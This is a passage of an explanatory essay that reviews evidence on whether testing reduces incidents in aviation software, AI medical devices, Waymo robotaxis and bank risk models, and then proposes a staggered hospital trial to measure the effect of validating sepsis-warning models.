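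Rushby thought the standard seemed to work but gave other possible reasons for the good safety record. Investigators study every accident, and the industry applies the lessons. New aircraft resemble old ones, and a few experienced companies build most of their systems. Aircraft makers also used to supervise these suppliers closely, though Rushby warned that they were doing so less as they outsourced more work.

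Software can also make flying safer by adding safety functions. Systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain have largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths. A falling accident rate is therefore partly a result of new safety functions, not of testing alone.

Rushby also tried to separate the effect of the standard from that of ordinary testing, using the formula

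P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Software is "imperfect" if it contains any fault that could eventually cause a safety failure. Rushby estimated from known incidents that recent flight software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Aircraft makers also test the whole aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. Rushby thought this testing could plausibly keep the chance that imperfect software fails in a given hour below 1 in 1,000. Dividing the overall failure rate by this figure gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that software developed to level A is imperfect. If the standard alone had to meet the target of one failure in a billion hours, that chance would have to be about one in a billion. Both of Rushby's inputs are rough, but they show how much of the safety record could come from testing outside the standard.

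In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, written at NASA after a 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway argue that nobody has properly measured whether standards such as DO-178C work, or even agreed on what "work" means. A standard could reduce coding errors, teach developers good habits, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give regulators the power to demand changes. Measuring each of these effects would require a different study. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard.

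One proposal from the workshop was to check whether software at higher assurance levels has fewer dangerous faults. The standard requires more testing at level A than at level C, so if it works, level A software should have fewer of these faults. But companies may also put their best engineers on level A projects, which could produce the same result. Companies rarely publish their fault records, which may not be comparable anyway, since one company might log every fault and another only those that remain after the first round of tests.

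### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices allow a more direct comparison, because companies have sold hundreds of AI devices that underwent very different amounts of testing. Nearly all reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to run a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the test. Some makers run one anyway, others test on past records, and others report no clinical testing.

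*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the recall records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers had recalled 60 of them at least once. After adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. If 4% of the devices with reported validation had been recalled, that ratio would mean about 10% of the others had been.

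Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too soon. The companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault, and the study did not adjust for the number of units in use.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company that watches its products closely may find more faults and issue more recalls, while another may fix the same fault with a software update without calling it a recall. Companies may also have tested some of the devices "without reported validation" but not said so in the FDA's public summaries. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

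A follow-up by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar difference in the raw figures. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those with no information either way.

This difference shrank considerably when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, the adjusted chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. The uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the gap between them.

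Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after release, which may have removed some of the effect of testing. If poor testing leads to malfunctions that lead to recalls, comparing only devices with the same malfunctions hides part of that harm.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, looked at reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths instead of recalls. They used a language model to identify which of the FDA's summaries of more than 1,200 AI devices mentioned clinical testing, and its classifications matched human reviewers' 81% of the time. Devices with clinical testing received a first report at 0.43 times the rate of other devices.

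Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and testing may not be the whole explanation. Clinical testing was associated with similar drops in reports of software faults (to 0.39 times the rate without it) and hardware faults (to 0.48 times). A trial of a complete device can reveal faulty hardware, but a check of an algorithm's accuracy usually would not. The similar drops may mean that companies that run clinical tests also build better devices, or that fewer people use the devices they test.

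The table gives all three results in the same direction, so a number above 1 means more incidents for devices with less evidence.

| Study | Outcome | Ratio for devices lacking evidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Kramer and colleagues | Odds of any recall | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Ren and colleagues | Rate of first recall, study information missing | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Li and colleagues | Rate of first incident report | 2.3 | 1.3 to 4.2 |

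These three studies draw on many of the same devices and FDA records, so their findings are not independent. The number of patients in clinical trials was also the most useful predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that predicts recalls, but the tool was built on data that Lee, Kramer and colleagues collected. The results are consistent with a benefit from clinical testing, but its size is very uncertain.

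Most of this testing measured how accurate a device was rather than whether patients did better. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the great majority of cleared devices have no linked prospective study of outcomes that matter to patients.

### Waymo's crash rate

Robotaxis provide much better data on exposure, because one company, Alphabet's Waymo, publishes its mileage. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and had about 180 crashes in which someone was injured. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which makes its rate 82% lower. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

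The estimated crash rate for human drivers depends on several adjustments. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Its cars are newer than average, but this seems to explain little of the reduction. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven cars and 90% below those for recent models.

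The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, checked the comparison with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies must file with the US government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of 736 incidents involving self-driving cars met or might have met this standard.

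They then compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024, leaving out freeways.

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 222 billion | |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, but the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is still 60% to 75%. The rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be injured.

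The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, using an area that included Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo put it at 6.71 after weighting the figure towards the streets its cars use and adding unreported crashes. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers by either measure, though Teoh and colleagues' study is not fully independent because it used Waymo's own mileage figures.

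Neither study shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. That total also combines miles from many versions of Waymo's software, and each version could have a different risk.

The low crash rate is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from testing. The cars also have better sensors than people, never drive drunk, keep to speed limits and can ask staff for help. All of them passed Waymo's checks before release, so there is no group of less tested Waymo cars to compare them with. Testing may also lower the crash rate by keeping cars off roads they cannot handle, which makes its effect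 hard to separate from the effect of the operational design domain.

Comparing companies that test to different standards would help show whether testing lowers the number of incidents. Waymo's rival Cruise stopped operating robotaxis after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, because US law does not require companies to publish their mileage and most release little or none.

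Events in November 2026 showed that testing still misses some faults. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The 82% figure leaves out freeways and counts only crashes, so these events do not contradict it, but they do show that a low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

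### Stress tests and risk at banks

Bank supervisors stress-test some banks and not others, which gives economists a comparison group. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests*, found that stress-tested banks lent less, especially to riskier borrowers. But the tests began in 2009 with the 19 largest US banks, which also faced other new rules after the financial crisis, so the tests may not explain all of the difference.

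*The Disciplining Effect of Supervisory Scrutiny in the EU-Wide Stress Test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring the effect of review itself. In the European test, banks project their own losses and supervisors challenge the projections. Banks that took part in 2016 later reduced their credit risk compared with banks that did not, and the reduction was larger for banks that supervisors had scrutinised more intensively. Higher capital requirements resulting from the test did not have a similar effect. However, supervisors choose which banks to scrutinise, and a bank that drew their attention because it looked risky might have cut its risk anyway.

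These studies measure how much risk banks take, not how often banks fail or their models go wrong. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the models directly. In 2007, German banks began to use their own default models to calculate capital. They moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the old and new rules at the same time.

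The study found that the banks' models systematically understated risk. In a 2016 version, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the models' predictions. A bad economy cannot easily explain the whole gap, because banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from lower capital requirements. Supervisors had approved these models, so their approval did not prevent the problem. The ECB's later inspections also found many severe deficiencies in approved models. But the study compared two sets of capital rules, not models with more and less validation, so it cannot show how much worse the predictions would have been without any review.

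### A study that could measure the effect

No controlled or before-and-after study seems to have measured whether validating machine-learning models reduces incidents. Similarly, evidence that governance processes in healthcare reduce patient harm "remains limited", according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. They cite a 2026 review that found 77 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare organisations and called for research on whether such frameworks make a difference.

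Experiments support one part of the argument that testing reduces incidents. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Testing should prevent some errors if it identifies such models and someone then keeps them away from clinicians.

Hospitals could measure the overall effect of a new testing procedure by adopting it in stages. Suppose 40 hospitals use models that warn of sepsis. Researchers randomly divide the hospitals into four groups of ten. Every six months, the hospitals in another group start testing their models on local patients, with a rule for restricting or switching off any model that fails.

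| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Months 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old checks | New tests | New tests | New tests | New tests |
| 2 | Old checks | Old checks | New tests | New tests | New tests |
| 3 | Old checks | Old checks | Old checks | New tests | New tests |
| 4 | Old checks | Old checks | Old checks | Old checks | New tests |

In most periods, some hospitals use the new tests while others are still waiting for them. Researchers can compare the two groups in the same months, so a bad flu season or a new treatment does not distort the result. The hospitals that wait keep their existing checks, so no patient loses protection.

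All the hospitals would need to define an incident in the same way from the first month, for example as a sepsis patient receiving antibiotics late. Reviewers could count incidents by examining a random sample of patient records without knowing which hospitals had adopted the tests. Staff reports would be unreliable, because a hospital that starts testing may also notice more problems, and its reported rate could rise while the true rate fell. The sample should include patients at hospitals that switched their model off, since removing a bad model is one way testing can help.

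The size of the study depends on how common the incidents are. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents needed under the old checks is about

*E* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + 1/*r*) / (ln *r*)²

where *r* is the new incident rate divided by the old one, and equal numbers of patients are under each system. For a 30% reduction, *r* is 0.7 and *E* is about 150. If one patient in 1,000 has an incident, the study needs about 300,000 patients in total, or 250 a month at each hospital. It would need more in practice, because patients at the same hospital share the same staff and model. The sepsis study at Michigan covered nearly 40,000 hospital stays, so these numbers are within reach.

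Lenders could use the same design, counting wrongly declined applicants or badly priced loans as incidents. For self-driving cars, regulators would first have to collect better data. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month and location, and that the government keep one clear record for each crash. Regulators could then introduce a new test requirement in stages and compare crash rates.

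The design would not work for catastrophic aircraft failures, which are far too rare. Researchers would have to count more common events, such as wrong advisories from a collision-avoidance system, and estimate how many would have led to a collision.
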